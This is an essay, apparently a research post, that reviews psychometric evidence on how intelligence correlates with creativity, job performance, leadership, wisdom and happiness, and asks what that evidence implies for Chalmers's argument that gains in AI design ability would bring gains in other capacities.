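Designing something new takes original ideas, and some psychologists doubt that intelligence tests capture originality. Psychologists usually measure originality with tests of divergent thinking, which ask for many different answers to an open question, such as how one could use a brick. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, review two recent meta-analyses. One, by Anne Gerwig and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and divergent thinking. The correlation rose to between 0.31 and 0.37 under test-like conditions when the instructions told people to be creative and the researchers scored their answers for originality. Several studies that corrected for measurement error put the correlation at about 0.40.

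These correlations are lower than most of those between ordinary mental tests. Wai and Brown cite averages of 0.53 to 0.64 among narrow cognitive abilities. Divergent thinking therefore seems to belong to the positive manifold, but to correlate more weakly with other mental tests than vocabulary or matrix puzzles do.

The other meta-analysis, by Maciej Karwowski and colleagues, covers what people have actually created. Intelligence correlated with creative achievement at only 0.16, or 0.21 after correcting for unreliable measures, whose random variation pulls the observed correlation towards zero. For achievement in science, the uncorrected figure was 0.19. In most of the studies, people reported their own achievements on a questionnaire. Because major achievements are rare and the meta-analysis left out studies of gifted samples, it provides little evidence about the people who produce most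 of them.

According to the threshold hypothesis, intelligence helps creativity only up to a certain point. If true, this would weaken the argument from g, which depends on the relation holding far above the average. But Wai and Brown find little support for the hypothesis. The studies in its favour were mostly small and put the threshold at different levels, and larger studies found none. J. P. Guilford, who popularised the hypothesis, could not confirm it. The studies of precocious children also count against it, because patents became more common with higher scores even within the top 1 per cent.

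The weaker claim that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for creative achievement has more support. Karwowski and colleagues found that people with below-average reasoning ability in childhood seldom achieve much creatively later in life, and that many able children don't either.

### School and work

The target capacities differ in how much they resemble the tests, and school mathematics resembles them very closely. In 2007 Ian Deary and colleagues published a study of more than 70,000 English children who had taken mental tests at 11 and national examinations at 16. The children's g at 11 accounted for 58.6 per cent of the variance in their mathematics results, a correlation of 0.77, so Chalmers was right to expect a close relation with calculation. For art and design, g accounted for 18.1 per cent of the variance, a correlation of 0.43.

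The size of the correlation between intelligence and job performance is in dispute. In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter put it at 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity, with lower values for unskilled work and higher ones for professional and managerial jobs. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed the evidence and got 0.31. A later meta-analysis by Sackett and other colleagues, which included only studies from this century, found 0.22. Intelligence accounts for 26 per cent of the variance in job performance if the correlation is 0.51, but only 5 per cent if it is 0.22.

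The gap between the first two estimates comes mostly from corrections. Suppose that test scores correlate at 0.24 with supervisors' ratings in a group of employees. Supervisors often disagree with one another, and a typical estimate of the reliability of their ratings is 0.60. To correct for this, researchers divide by the square root of the reliability:

0.24 / √0.60 = 0.31.

The correction for range restriction depends on u, the standard deviation of test scores among the employees divided by the standard deviation in the population of interest. If r is the correlation among employees, the correlation in that population is

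(r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²).

If the employees' scores vary two-thirds as much as the population's (u = 0.67), the formula raises the correlation from 0.31 to 0.44. If their scores vary as much as the population's (u = 1), the correlation stays at 0.31.

Sackett and colleagues think that earlier researchers assumed far too much range restriction. Most of the studies tested people who already had the job, and employers had rarely used that test to hire them, so selection should have narrowed the spread of scores only a little. The earlier correction also treated the whole workforce as the applicant pool for every job, although the people who apply for a particular job, such as engineer or cleaner, are more alike than the workforce as a whole. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran replied that existing employees have also been selected, since education, earlier jobs and promotions all sort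 people by ability, and that researchers should still correct for this.

Part of this dispute is about which population is relevant. An employer wants to know how well a test will sort applicants, so the lower estimates seem better there. The argument from g is about human abilities in general, so the whole population is more relevant, and some correction for restricted range is reasonable. But nobody has observed a random sample of people working as engineers, so the corrected number always involves extrapolation. Supervisors' ratings also reflect effort and likeability, not only skill.

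The treatment of range restriction cannot fully explain the decline to 0.22, because the newer studies also had lower correlations before any correction. Jobs may have changed, with more teamwork and less routine production, or employers may now rate different qualities. The earlier consensus that intelligence correlates at 0.51 with job performance is outdated.

### Leadership and politics

Leadership matters here because it involves some of the capacities that people fear in a very advanced AI system, such as strategy and influence over others. In 2004, Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for range restriction. Many of the studies measured leadership by how others perceived a person, so the correlation may partly reflect people's expectation that leaders seem intelligent.

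Very intelligent managers may even be seen as worse leaders than somewhat less intelligent ones. In 2017 John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers in private companies and asked their colleagues to rate how they led. The ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. The study did not measure the managers' results. In 1985 Simonton had predicted a peak at roughly this level, on the theory that followers find it hard to understand a leader who is much more intelligent than they are. If that is the reason, the managers with the highest test scores may have planned as well as anyone but communicated less well with their staff.

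Sweden, like Finland, has test scores for most men of several generations. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues used them in 2017 to study who goes into politics. Elected politicians scored higher than the population they represented on both the intelligence test and a psychologist's assessment of leadership potential. They also scored higher than their own brothers, so family privilege does not fully explain the difference. Voters and parties thus seem to select for intelligence to some extent, though winning office does not show that someone governs well. The politicians' higher leadership scores suggest that other qualities count too.

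### One-sided reasoning and wisdom

Someone can reason well and still use that ability to defend what they already believe, a tendency psychologists call myside bias. In 2007 Keith Stanovich and Richard West asked 1,484 university students to rate contentious factual claims that touched on their own habits or identity. Smokers, for example, were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The researchers found very little evidence that this gap was narrower among more intelligent students, as it would be if intelligence protected people from the bias. In a 2013 review with Maggie Toplak, they concluded that myside bias has almost no relation to intelligence.

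University students vary less in ability than the general population, so range restriction may hide part of a relation between ability and how fairly people treat the other side's evidence. It is unlikely to be the main reason the relation looks weak, because Stanovich and West found that in similar groups of students, those with higher ability made some other reasoning errors less often. Stanovich, West and Toplak later built a long test of rational thinking, with problems on probability, scientific reasoning and financial choices, and its total score correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7. So g predicts how well people solve reasoning problems that have a right answer, but it is a weak predictor of whether they will treat the other side's evidence fairly.

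Chalmers expected wisdom to correlate less well with intelligence than calculation does. Igor Grossmann and his colleagues measure wise reasoning by asking people to discuss conflicts between groups or individuals. Raters then score whether each person recognises the limits of their own knowledge, considers other points of view, expects circumstances to change and looks for a compromise. These scores correlate only weakly with intelligence tests. In a 2023 meta-analysis of thirty years of wisdom research, Mengxi Dong, Nic Weststrate and Marc Fournier singled out openness to experience and well-being, but not intelligence, as traits that go with wisdom both when researchers use self-reports and when they rate people's performance.

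The evidence therefore fits Chalmers's view, but "wisdom" is harder to measure than arithmetic. Raters must judge open-ended answers, which adds chance variation and lowers every correlation. They also reward compromise and modesty, and a person could reasonably think some conflicts call for neither. A better measure might correlate more strongly with g, though it would have to be very different to match the 0.77 for mathematics.

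### Happiness

Of the things we value, happiness is the least like what intelligence tests measure, and Chalmers doubted that it correlates with design capacity at all. In 2012 Ruut Veenhoven and Yowon Choi reviewed 23 studies and found that, within a country, more intelligent people were on balance no happier than others. Grossmann and colleagues also found no relation between intelligence and well-being in a sample of 241 American adults, although people who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied and had better relationships.

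The precocious children whom Lubinski and colleagues followed, the top 0.01 per cent, were about as satisfied with their lives in their thirties as people in general. A group this select scores on average about four standard deviations above the mean on the test that selected it. If life satisfaction correlated with test scores at only 0.1, the group should be about 0.4 standard deviations more satisfied than average, which would probably show up among 380 people. The comparison uses published norms from other samples, so there could still be a small effect.

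None of these data bear on the capacity to create happy systems, because they only tell us about traits that people have themselves.

### Studies that measure design and a target capacity together

All the results so far relate one capacity to test scores, and few studies have measured both design and a target capacity in the same people. Science is the best-covered target capacity. In a 2009 study, Pierre Azoulay, Waverly Ding and Toby Stuart followed 3,862 academic life scientists and found that those who patented also published more articles, though the articles were no better in quality. One discovery can lead to both a patent and an article, so this may be weaker evidence of a link between two separate capacities than it seems.

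*Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2019) examined leadership among 714 people who in 1992 were in their first or second year at leading American graduate schools of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Twenty-five years later, some had become leaders, for example full professors at research universities, chief executives or senior government officials. Cognitive abilities made some difference to who became a leader, but so did interests, values and personality, and the leaders worked longer hours. Since everyone in the group was technically able, the study mainly shows what separates leaders from other good scientists and engineers, and can't show how closely technical ability and leadership are related in the wider population.

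The results on tilt, which relate patents and literary works to the same pair of scores, suggest that design goes with some achievements more than others even after we account for overall ability. There seems to be no comparable study of persuasion, wise judgement or resistance to one-sided reasoning in inventors or programmers. We can't infer the missing correlations from each capacity's correlation with g, because two capacities that each correlate moderately with g can correlate positively, negatively or not at all with each other.

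## Does a correlation among people amount to the tracking the argument needs?

Few studies have measured design ability and a target capacity in the same people, so anyone making the argument from g has to infer the correlation between the two from how each correlates with g. This inference is weak unless both correlations with g are high. Even someone who measured the correlation directly would still have to show that a tendency among people amounts to strict or loose tracking.

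### From two correlations to a third

Let a be the correlation between g and design capacity, and b the correlation between g and the target capacity. If we measure everything in standard deviations from the average, we can split each capacity into a part that g predicts and a remainder that has no correlation with g:

design = a × g + √(1 − a²) × U

target = b × g + √(1 − b²) × V.

U and V stand for everything else that makes people differ, such as narrower abilities, training and interests. If c is the correlation between U and V, the correlation between design and the target is

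r = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × c.

We can't work out c from a and b, and it can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. So r can lie anywhere from ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) to ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, proves this and shows that r can reach both ends of the range.

Suppose a and b are both 0.5, which would be high for most of the achievements in the previous section. Then r = 0.25 + 0.75c, so r can range from −0.5 to 1. If g is the only link between the two capacities, c is 0 and r is 0.25, but if c is −1/3, r is 0.

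An exam total shows how the lowest value could arise. Suppose that pupils' marks in history and physics vary equally and correlate at −0.5. Each subject then correlates at +0.5 with the total of the two marks, even though pupils who do well in one tend to do badly in the other. Two tests in an ordinary battery could not be related this way, because those tests all correlate positively, but the batteries do not include tests of design, persuasion or wisdom.

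Good Morning America describes a real baseball example that Langford, Schwertman and Owens published in 2001. Among New York Yankees players who had batted more than 300 times in the previous year, those who hit more triples had more base hits, and those with more base hits had more home runs. But players who hit more triples tended to hit fewer home runs, perhaps because triples depend more on speed and home runs more on strength.

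We can picture each variable as an arrow, with the correlation between two variables equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. If design and the target are each 60 degrees from g, the angle between them can be anything from 0 degrees (r = 1) to 120 degrees (r = −0.5). To guarantee a positive correlation between them, their angles from g must add up to less than 90 degrees.

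The equivalent condition in R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* is that a² + b² must exceed 1. If a and b are equal, each must be above 0.71. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, calculate how large a and b must be to guarantee a minimum value of r when the variables come from different studies. To guarantee that r is at least 0.5, for example, a and b must each be at least 0.87 if they are equal.

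Most of the measured correlations fall well short of this. If we treat each test score as a measure of g, invention correlates with g at about 0.3 and leadership at 0.27, so the correlation r between invention and leadership could be anywhere from −0.84 to almost 1. Replacing leadership with school mathematics, which correlates with g at 0.77, narrows the range to between −0.38 and 0.84. Programmers' job performance, at 0.73, is the only measure of design that correlates with g strongly enough to guarantee a positive r with school mathematics. Even then, r could be as low as 0.13, and the 0.73 is probably too high.

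The extremes are unlikely, though. The LessWrong post also proves that if the three arrows point in random directions, subject to the given correlations a and b, r averages ab. So if we know nothing else, two positive correlations with g are some evidence that design and the target correlate positively too. But the expected correlation is often tiny, and for invention and leadership it is 0.3 × 0.27, or about 0.08.

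We may also know something about what causes the correlations. One commenter on the post points out that two variables correlated with a third often correlate with each other when the third causes both or lies on a causal path between them, but not when both cause the third. The exam total is an example of the last case, since the two marks determine it. Narrower abilities also matter. Among very able children, those relatively stronger in mathematics were more likely to earn patents, and those relatively stronger in verbal ability were more likely to produce literary works. This suggests that c may be negative for design and writing, though it could be positive for design and another capacity that draws on spatial ability.

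### How often the better designer is also better at something else

Suppose that someone did measure design and a target capacity in the same people and found a strong correlation. Strict tracking would still fail, because it allows no exceptions. If both traits follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and we pick two people at random, the one who is higher in design is also higher in the target with probability

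1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The better designer in a pair is also better at the other thing in 58 per cent of pairs at r = 0.25, 67 per cent at 0.5 and 80 per cent at 0.8. Even at 0.99, the better designer is worse at the other thing in about one pair out of 20. The chance that the two orders disagree is the angle between the arrows divided by 180 degrees, so at r = 0.5 it is 60/180, or one in three.

In *Kendall's Tau for Elliptical Distributions* (2001), Lindskog, McNeil and Schmock trace the calculation back to 1889 and prove that it also holds for a wider family of distributions, some of which have many more extreme values than the normal distribution. So the exceptions don't depend on human abilities following a normal distribution exactly.

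Many of the exceptions come from pairs of people who are almost equal in design ability. At r = 0.5, if one person is 2 standard deviations ahead of the other in design ability, the chance that they are also ahead in the target rises to 79 per cent, and with a gap of 4 standard deviations it is 95 per cent. A believer in the correlation premise can reasonably say that large gaps are the ones that matter for AI, but this already weakens the premise from a rule to a tendency.

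Strict tracking also requires comparing ratios, so both scales need a meaningful zero, which IQ scores don't have. We can compare differences between IQs but not ratios, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as smart as one with an IQ of 70 (Riot IQ, 2025).

The zero point of the IQ scale is a convention, and changing it changes the ratios between scores. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, someone with an IQ of 125 scores 1.25 times the average. If we move the average to 500 and the standard deviation to 100, the same person scores 1.33 times the average. Every correlation stays the same, so a correlation can't show whether one capacity rises in proportion to another. Evidence for strict tracking would have to use scales with a real zero, such as a count of the working programs someone writes in a week.

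Because of these problems, correlations with g can't establish Chalmers's self-amplification premise. His correlation premise is unaffected because it needs only loose tracking.

### The best in one trait are seldom the best in another

*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) argues that when two traits correlate imperfectly, we should expect the people with the most of one not to be the people with the most of the other, even if more of one is always better for the other. The average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but thousands of taller American men don't play in the league. The fastest servers in tennis are very good players but not the best of their time.

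His explanation uses an invented case in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are uncorrelated. Suppose that 10 people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 people are 3 above. The 10 are richer on average. But a few of the 500 will also be extremely conscientious, while probably none of the 10 will. If we add each person's two scores, the highest expected total is about 5.5 among the 10 and about 6.0 among the 500. The richest person will therefore probably come from the larger, less intelligent group.

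Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, gives the general formula. If two normal traits correlate at r, people who are x standard deviations above average on one are rx above average on the other, and their scores on the other have a variance of 1 − r². Take people who are 4 standard deviations above average in design, about one in 32,000. At r = 0.5 they average only 2 standard deviations above the mean in the target capacity, a level that about one person in 44 reaches. (Lewis uses the same example but calls the 0.5 an R-square, which is a slip for r.)

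Very few people who are extreme in design ability are equally extreme in the target capacity. If the correlation is 0.5, someone 2 standard deviations above the mean in design has a 12 per cent chance of being at least as far above it in the target. The chance falls to 4 per cent for someone 3 standard deviations above the mean in design, 1 per cent at 4, and about 0.03 per cent at 6. Meyer shows that with normal distributions and any correlation below 1, the chance approaches zero as design ability increases.

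Other distributions can behave differently. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Why the tails come apart*, one reader mentions the stock market, where sectors that usually move more or less independently all fall together in a crash. Commenters also discuss a simulation in which the predictor varied enormously and the other influences on the outcome varied little, so predictor and outcome lay almost on a straight line, even at the extremes. AI might resemble this simulation if design capacity varied far more between systems than anything else that affects the target.

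We can also easily overestimate how much abilities diverge at the top. If we look only at people who have done very well overall, those who are weaker in one ability must be stronger in another, or they would not be in the group. For example, if design and persuasion correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, they correlate at about −0.55 among the 1 per cent of people with the highest sum of the two. A company full of excellent engineers who are bad at persuasion is therefore poor evidence that the two abilities are opposed.

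The average level of the target still rises with design ability, which is the important point for the argument about AI. At r = 0.5, people who are 2, 4 and 6 standard deviations above the mean in design ability are on average 1, 2 and 3 above it in the target. Lewis makes the same point about basketball, where a player of 6 feet 11 is still a better bet than one of 6 feet 4. Loose tracking allows for this kind of lag but not for exceptions. In the normal model, an outstanding designer always has some chance of falling below any given level of the target.

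### Beyond the human range

Loose tracking is a claim about what happens as design capacity rises without limit. Studies of people cover a narrow range of design capacity, and very different relations can look the same within that range.

Suppose that human design capacity G runs from 1 to 2 on some scale, and that the target capacity is

H = 10G/(G + 1).

The least able designers then have H = 5 and the most able have H = 6.7. If people are spread evenly between the two ends, G and H correlate at more than 0.99. But H never reaches 10, however large G becomes, so loose tracking fails despite the nearly perfect correlation among people.

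Now suppose instead that H is 1 or G − 5, whichever is greater. Everyone in the human range has H = 1, so H doesn't vary among people and can't correlate with G. Above G = 6, H rises with G, reaching 2 at G = 7 and 95 at G = 100, and it exceeds any level we name if G is large enough. So loose tracking holds even though studies of people would find no relation between G and H. A correlation within the human range is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for loose tracking.

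Both formulas may be contrived, and a steady rise across the whole human range does seem a good reason to expect at least some further rise a small step beyond it. It is a much weaker reason to expect one over large steps, because many capacities have a ceiling. A speaker can't persuade more than everyone in the audience, and a doctor can't cure more than all of their patients. Correlations among mental tests also seem to weaken at higher ability, which is another reason not to extend a straight line very far.

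The argument can still be interesting if there is a ceiling. If the most persuasive system possible could win over almost any audience, most people would care, even though its success rate could never exceed 100 per cent. The argument's importance then depends on whether the ceiling is above the levels we care about, and we can learn little from data on people about where it is.

### A premise about probabilities

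Believers in the correlation premise can avoid many of these problems by claiming less. Chalmers says that capacities need not amplify themselves forever, only over as many generations as the conclusion requires, and that other weakenings are possible. He doesn't state the premise in terms of probabilities, but his argument allows it. The premise could then be that, for a particular level of the target capacity, some attainable level of design capacity makes a system likely to reach that target level.

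We can use Meyer's formula to see what correlation this would need. If design capacity is x standard deviations above the human average, the chance that the target capacity is more than h above it is

Φ((rx − h)/√(1 − r²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Take a designer who is 6 standard deviations above the human average, a level that about one person in a billion would reach. The table shows how strong the correlation must be for this designer to exceed various levels of the target.

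| Level of the target capacity | Correlation for an even chance | Correlation for a 90 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 0 | 0.21 |
| 2 above average (one person in 44) | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 4 above average (one person in 32,000) | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 6 above average (one person in a billion) | none below 1 | none |

The answer depends heavily on how good we expect the AI to be at the target capacity. A weak correlation is enough if the claim is only that a superb AI designer will probably be better than the average person at science or persuasion. If the claim is that it will probably match the best scientist among tens of thousands of people, the correlation must be about 0.8. If g were the only link between design and the target, it would have to correlate with both at about 0.89 to produce a correlation of 0.8. None of the correlations in the previous section is that high, although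 measurement error makes some of them too low.

A higher level of design capacity can make up for a weaker correlation. If design is 12 standard deviations above average instead of 6, a correlation of 0.43 gives a 90 per cent chance that the target capacity is more than 4 standard deviations above average. If a and b are both 0.5 and g is the only link, the correlation is 0.25, and design would have to be about 21 standard deviations above average to give the same chance. Someone who expects an explosion in design capacity may not see the need for such high levels as a problem.

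The premise is also more plausible if there are many systems, because Chalmers concludes only that some systems will have far more of the target capacity than people have, not that every good designer will. At r = 0.5, a designer 6 standard deviations above the mean in design ability has a 12 per cent chance of exceeding 4 on the target capacity. With 20 such designers whose target capacities varied independently, the chance that at least one would exceed 4 would be 93 per cent. But systems that share an architecture and training data may all have the same weaknesses, and then having 20 of them would raise the chance little above 12 per cent.

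All these figures assume that the straight line and the scatter around it continue unchanged beyond the range of people psychologists have tested. The most select group in the previous section averaged only about 4 standard deviations above the mean. Of the roughly eight billion people alive, we would expect only about eight to be more than 6 standard deviations above the mean.

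## Why do human abilities correlate, and is g a real thing?

We need to know what causes the correlations between human abilities to tell how far they extend and whether other kinds of mind would show them. If people differ in one resource that every mental task uses, machines that differ in a similar resource should show the same pattern. If the correlations come from how children learn, or from who has children with whom, machines may not show them.

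Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical summary of these correlations, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. Several thermometers agree because the temperature causes all their readings. An economic index summarises how companies are doing but does not cause their success. Psychologists disagree about whether g is more like the temperature or the index.

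### One resource behind every task

Spearman imagined mental energy flowing through the brain and driving separate "engines" for particular kinds of task. Arthur Jensen, the best-known modern defender of g, proposed instead that people differ in how fast or efficiently their brains process information. According to *Visual orientation discrimination skills*, his possible physiological explanations included brain size, nerve conduction speed and the rate at which the brain uses glucose.

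*Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog essay in defence of g, quotes an analogy from Jensen in which g is the charge in a battery that powers two electric motors. The motors do different jobs and have no parts in common, but both slow down as the battery runs flat.

Some of the best evidence for the single-resource account comes from very simple tasks. In 2001 Ian Deary, Geoff Der and Graeme Ford reported on 900 Scots in their fifties who had to press one of four buttons as soon as the matching digit appeared. Quicker people tended to score higher on a test of verbal and numerical reasoning, with a correlation of −0.49 between average response time and test score. Pressing the right button takes almost no knowledge or reasoning, which makes it plausible that both tasks depend on something basic. The single-resource account also explains why Johnson and colleagues got nearly the same g from three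 different test batteries.

Other researchers look for g in a brain network. In 2007 Rex Jung and Richard Haier reviewed 37 brain-imaging studies and linked intelligence to a network of mainly frontal and parietal areas. A network is a weaker kind of single cause because its areas do different jobs. If most tests rely on this network, their scores could correlate because the tests share many of the same areas, without all depending on any one resource.

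The main problem for single-resource accounts is that nobody has found the resource. It would have to correlate with g at close to 1, and no known candidate comes near that. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and intelligence at 0.24. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) cites about 0.4 for adults, but even then brain size would share only 16 per cent of its variance with intelligence. In 2012 Rogier Kievit and colleagues compared statistical models of the relation between g and the brain, and the best-fitting one had several separate brain properties jointly determining g. Better measurements might still reveal a single resource.

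### Tests that share many small parts

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations do not require a single cause. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916), he argued that Spearman's evidence for general ability was "by no means 'crucial'", because it was equally consistent with there being no such ability. He used dice throws to imitate test scores and obtained Spearman's hierarchy of correlations without any general factor.

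In the later version of his theory, the mind has a large number N of small independent elements, which he called bonds. He left open what they were, and suggested that some might be inherited and others learned. Each test uses a random selection of them, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in the elements selected. If one test uses a share p₁ of the elements and another a share p₂, we can expect them to have p₁p₂N elements in common. When all the elements vary equally, the correlation is the number in common divided by the geometric mean of the numbers the two tests use:

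r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂).

Suppose the four tests from the earlier example use shares of 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25 of the elements. Tests A and B should then correlate at √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56, and the other five correlations also come out as before. Each test's g loading is the square root of its share. If there are 100 elements, A uses 64 and B uses 49. A and B have about 31 elements in common, but only about three appear in all four tests.

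So two very different causal accounts produce the same correlations. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived Thomson's theory. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) concluded that Thomson's model and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different things about how the brain works.

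The best reason to believe in sampling is that it seems impossible to make a test that uses only one ability. A matrix puzzle takes vision, memory and the ability to work out a rule, and many other tests need at least one of these. Some overlap between tests is therefore almost inevitable, though it may not be enough to explain the whole positive manifold.

Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck objected that the correlations don't follow the overlaps we would expect. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards must have many elements in common, but scores on the two tasks correlate less than vocabulary does with copying patterns in blocks. Some very narrow tests also have high g loadings, although the theory ties high loadings to tests that use many elements. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. (Jensen also objected that brain damage can destroy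 one ability and spare others, which the next section takes up.)

Tredoux makes two more basic objections. He argues that an element which can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has cut g into pieces instead of getting rid of it. This is partly right, since someone's total strength across all the elements would predict their score on every test. But two people with the same total could be strong in quite different elements, which would not matter if g were a single resource. Tredoux also points out that the steps of a hard problem depend on one another, so something has to coordinate the elements, and adding up their contributions does not do this. That is a serious gap if the theory is meant as a literal account of thinking, but Thomson did not commit himself to that reading.

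If the sampling account is right, two tasks that each use 80 per cent of the mind's elements should correlate at 0.8. Performance on large, complicated jobs might therefore correlate more strongly than scores on narrow tests do, which would support the correlation premise. Leadership and creative achievement correlate only weakly with test scores, which gives this idea little support so far, though luck and opportunity also affect those outcomes.

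### Abilities that help one another grow

A third explanation is mutualism, the idea that abilities correlate because they help each other develop. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) borrows this idea from ecology. Its example is an imaginary survey in which lakes with better water also have more kinds of fish and plants. A biologist would not need to assume a general factor of lake quality to explain this, because clean water helps plants and plants help fish. Similarly, a larger vocabulary might help a child reason, and better reasoning might help the child work out what new words mean.

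Their equation for the growth of ability i is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other abilities j. Here xᵢ is the current level of the ability, aᵢ is its rate of growth, and Kᵢ is the level at which it would stop if it grew alone. The first term gives an S-shaped curve that flattens out at Kᵢ. The second adds the help from other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is the amount by which ability j helps ability i.

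Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. In their main simulation there are 16 abilities, every Mᵢⱼ is 0.05, and the limits Kᵢ are uncorrelated across people. Solving the 16 equations gives

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05.

Each ability ends up depending on the other abilities' limits as well as its own, so the abilities correlate even though the limits do not. The solution implies a correlation of about 0.51, and van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues found correlations close to 0.5 among 1,000 simulated people. When they set every Mᵢⱼ to zero, the correlations disappeared.

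The simulated abilities still all correlated positively when roughly a fifth of the interactions between them were harmful, as when practising one skill takes time from another. When abilities helped others in the same group more than those outside it, the simulation produced group factors with g above them, as in real test batteries. But no quantity in the model corresponds to g. One simulated person may do well because their memory can grow to a high level, and another because their language ability can.

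The best evidence comes from studies that test the same young people more than once. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about 18 months later. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in matrix reasoning, and those with better initial reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a g model or one in which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern among 227 children aged 6 to 8. They also used simulations to check that data like theirs could have favoured the other models if those had been true.

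None of these studies changed children's vocabulary experimentally, so a good school or a bookish home could have raised a child's vocabulary first and their reasoning later, which would look like one ability helping the other. Gilles Gignac pointed out that g is already as prominent at age three as it is later, whereas correlations that build up during development should be weaker in young children. He also argued that mutualism should leave extra correlations that a single factor can't explain, and found none. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan replied that his main premise was wrong, because mutualism and a one-factor model imply exactly the same correlations when all the interactions are equal.

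### Bottlenecks that many tasks share

In 2016 Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, an updated form of sampling. They replaced Thomson's unidentified elements with processes that psychologists study in the laboratory. Some are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others are executive processes, which control attention, update what we hold in memory and suppress distractions. Many kinds of task use these executive processes, but *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* stresses that no single process is required by every item on every test, so the theory does not include a general ability.

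The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, a strength in one specific process can make up for a weakness in another within the same domain, but nothing can make up for a weak executive process. For example, someone with a 50 per cent chance of keeping track of all the parts of a problem can expect to solve at most half of the verbal problems, however strong their verbal skills, and at most half of the spatial ones. *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap* describes the executive processes as a bottleneck on many different tasks. People with weaker executive processes do worse on all of these tasks, so the scores correlate.

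An experiment in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* supports this account. People did worse on difficult matrix puzzles when a second task occupied their executive processes, but not when it occupied only their short-term memory for sounds or images.

The theory can also explain why correlations seem to weaken at high ability. Among people with strong executive processes, the bottleneck rarely limits scores, so their scores depend more on specific skills, which need not correlate. This would weaken the correlation premise, because a system whose general processes were good enough for every task could keep improving at design without improving at anything else.

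The weak point is the evidence for the executive processes. In 2019 Alodie Rey-Mermet and colleagues measured them by people's accuracy on a range of attention tasks. The scores did not form a coherent factor and were unrelated to either working memory or fluid intelligence. The tasks may not capture the right processes, but until someone can measure the proposed bottlenecks well, it will be hard to show that they cause the positive manifold.

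### Influences on the whole brain

Two abilities could also correlate without sharing any mental process, if the same outside influences affect both. Lead poisoning in early childhood can damage many parts of the brain, and a good school improves both reading and arithmetic. If the same influences account for half the variance in each of two abilities, the abilities will correlate at 0.5.

Genes are probably the most important influence of this kind. Thousands of genetic variants have tiny effects on test scores, and many affect several abilities at once. Researchers measure the overlap with a genetic correlation, which shows how closely the genetic effects on one trait match those on another. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* cites a 2004 review by Robert Plomin and Frank Spinath that put the genetic correlations among cognitive abilities close to 1.

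More recent DNA studies find less overlap than that. In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and colleagues analysed seven cognitive tests from UK Biobank, a large health study, with up to about 330,000 people per test. A genetic general factor accounted for 58 per cent of the genetic variance in the tests on average, ranging from 9 to 95 per cent across tests. In 2022 Francesca Procopio and colleagues combined results from many twin studies of specific abilities, such as processing speed and quantitative knowledge. After they removed the variance these abilities share with g, the remaining variance was 53 per cent heritable on average. So genes contribute a lot to the positive manifold, but they also make people better at some things than others.

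We cannot tell from genetic overlap which of the other explanations is right, because a genetic variant could affect a single resource, one of Thomson's elements, or an ability that then helps others to grow. Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, points out that if we added someone's height to their blood fat level, the sum would be heritable because both parts are, but it would mean nothing.

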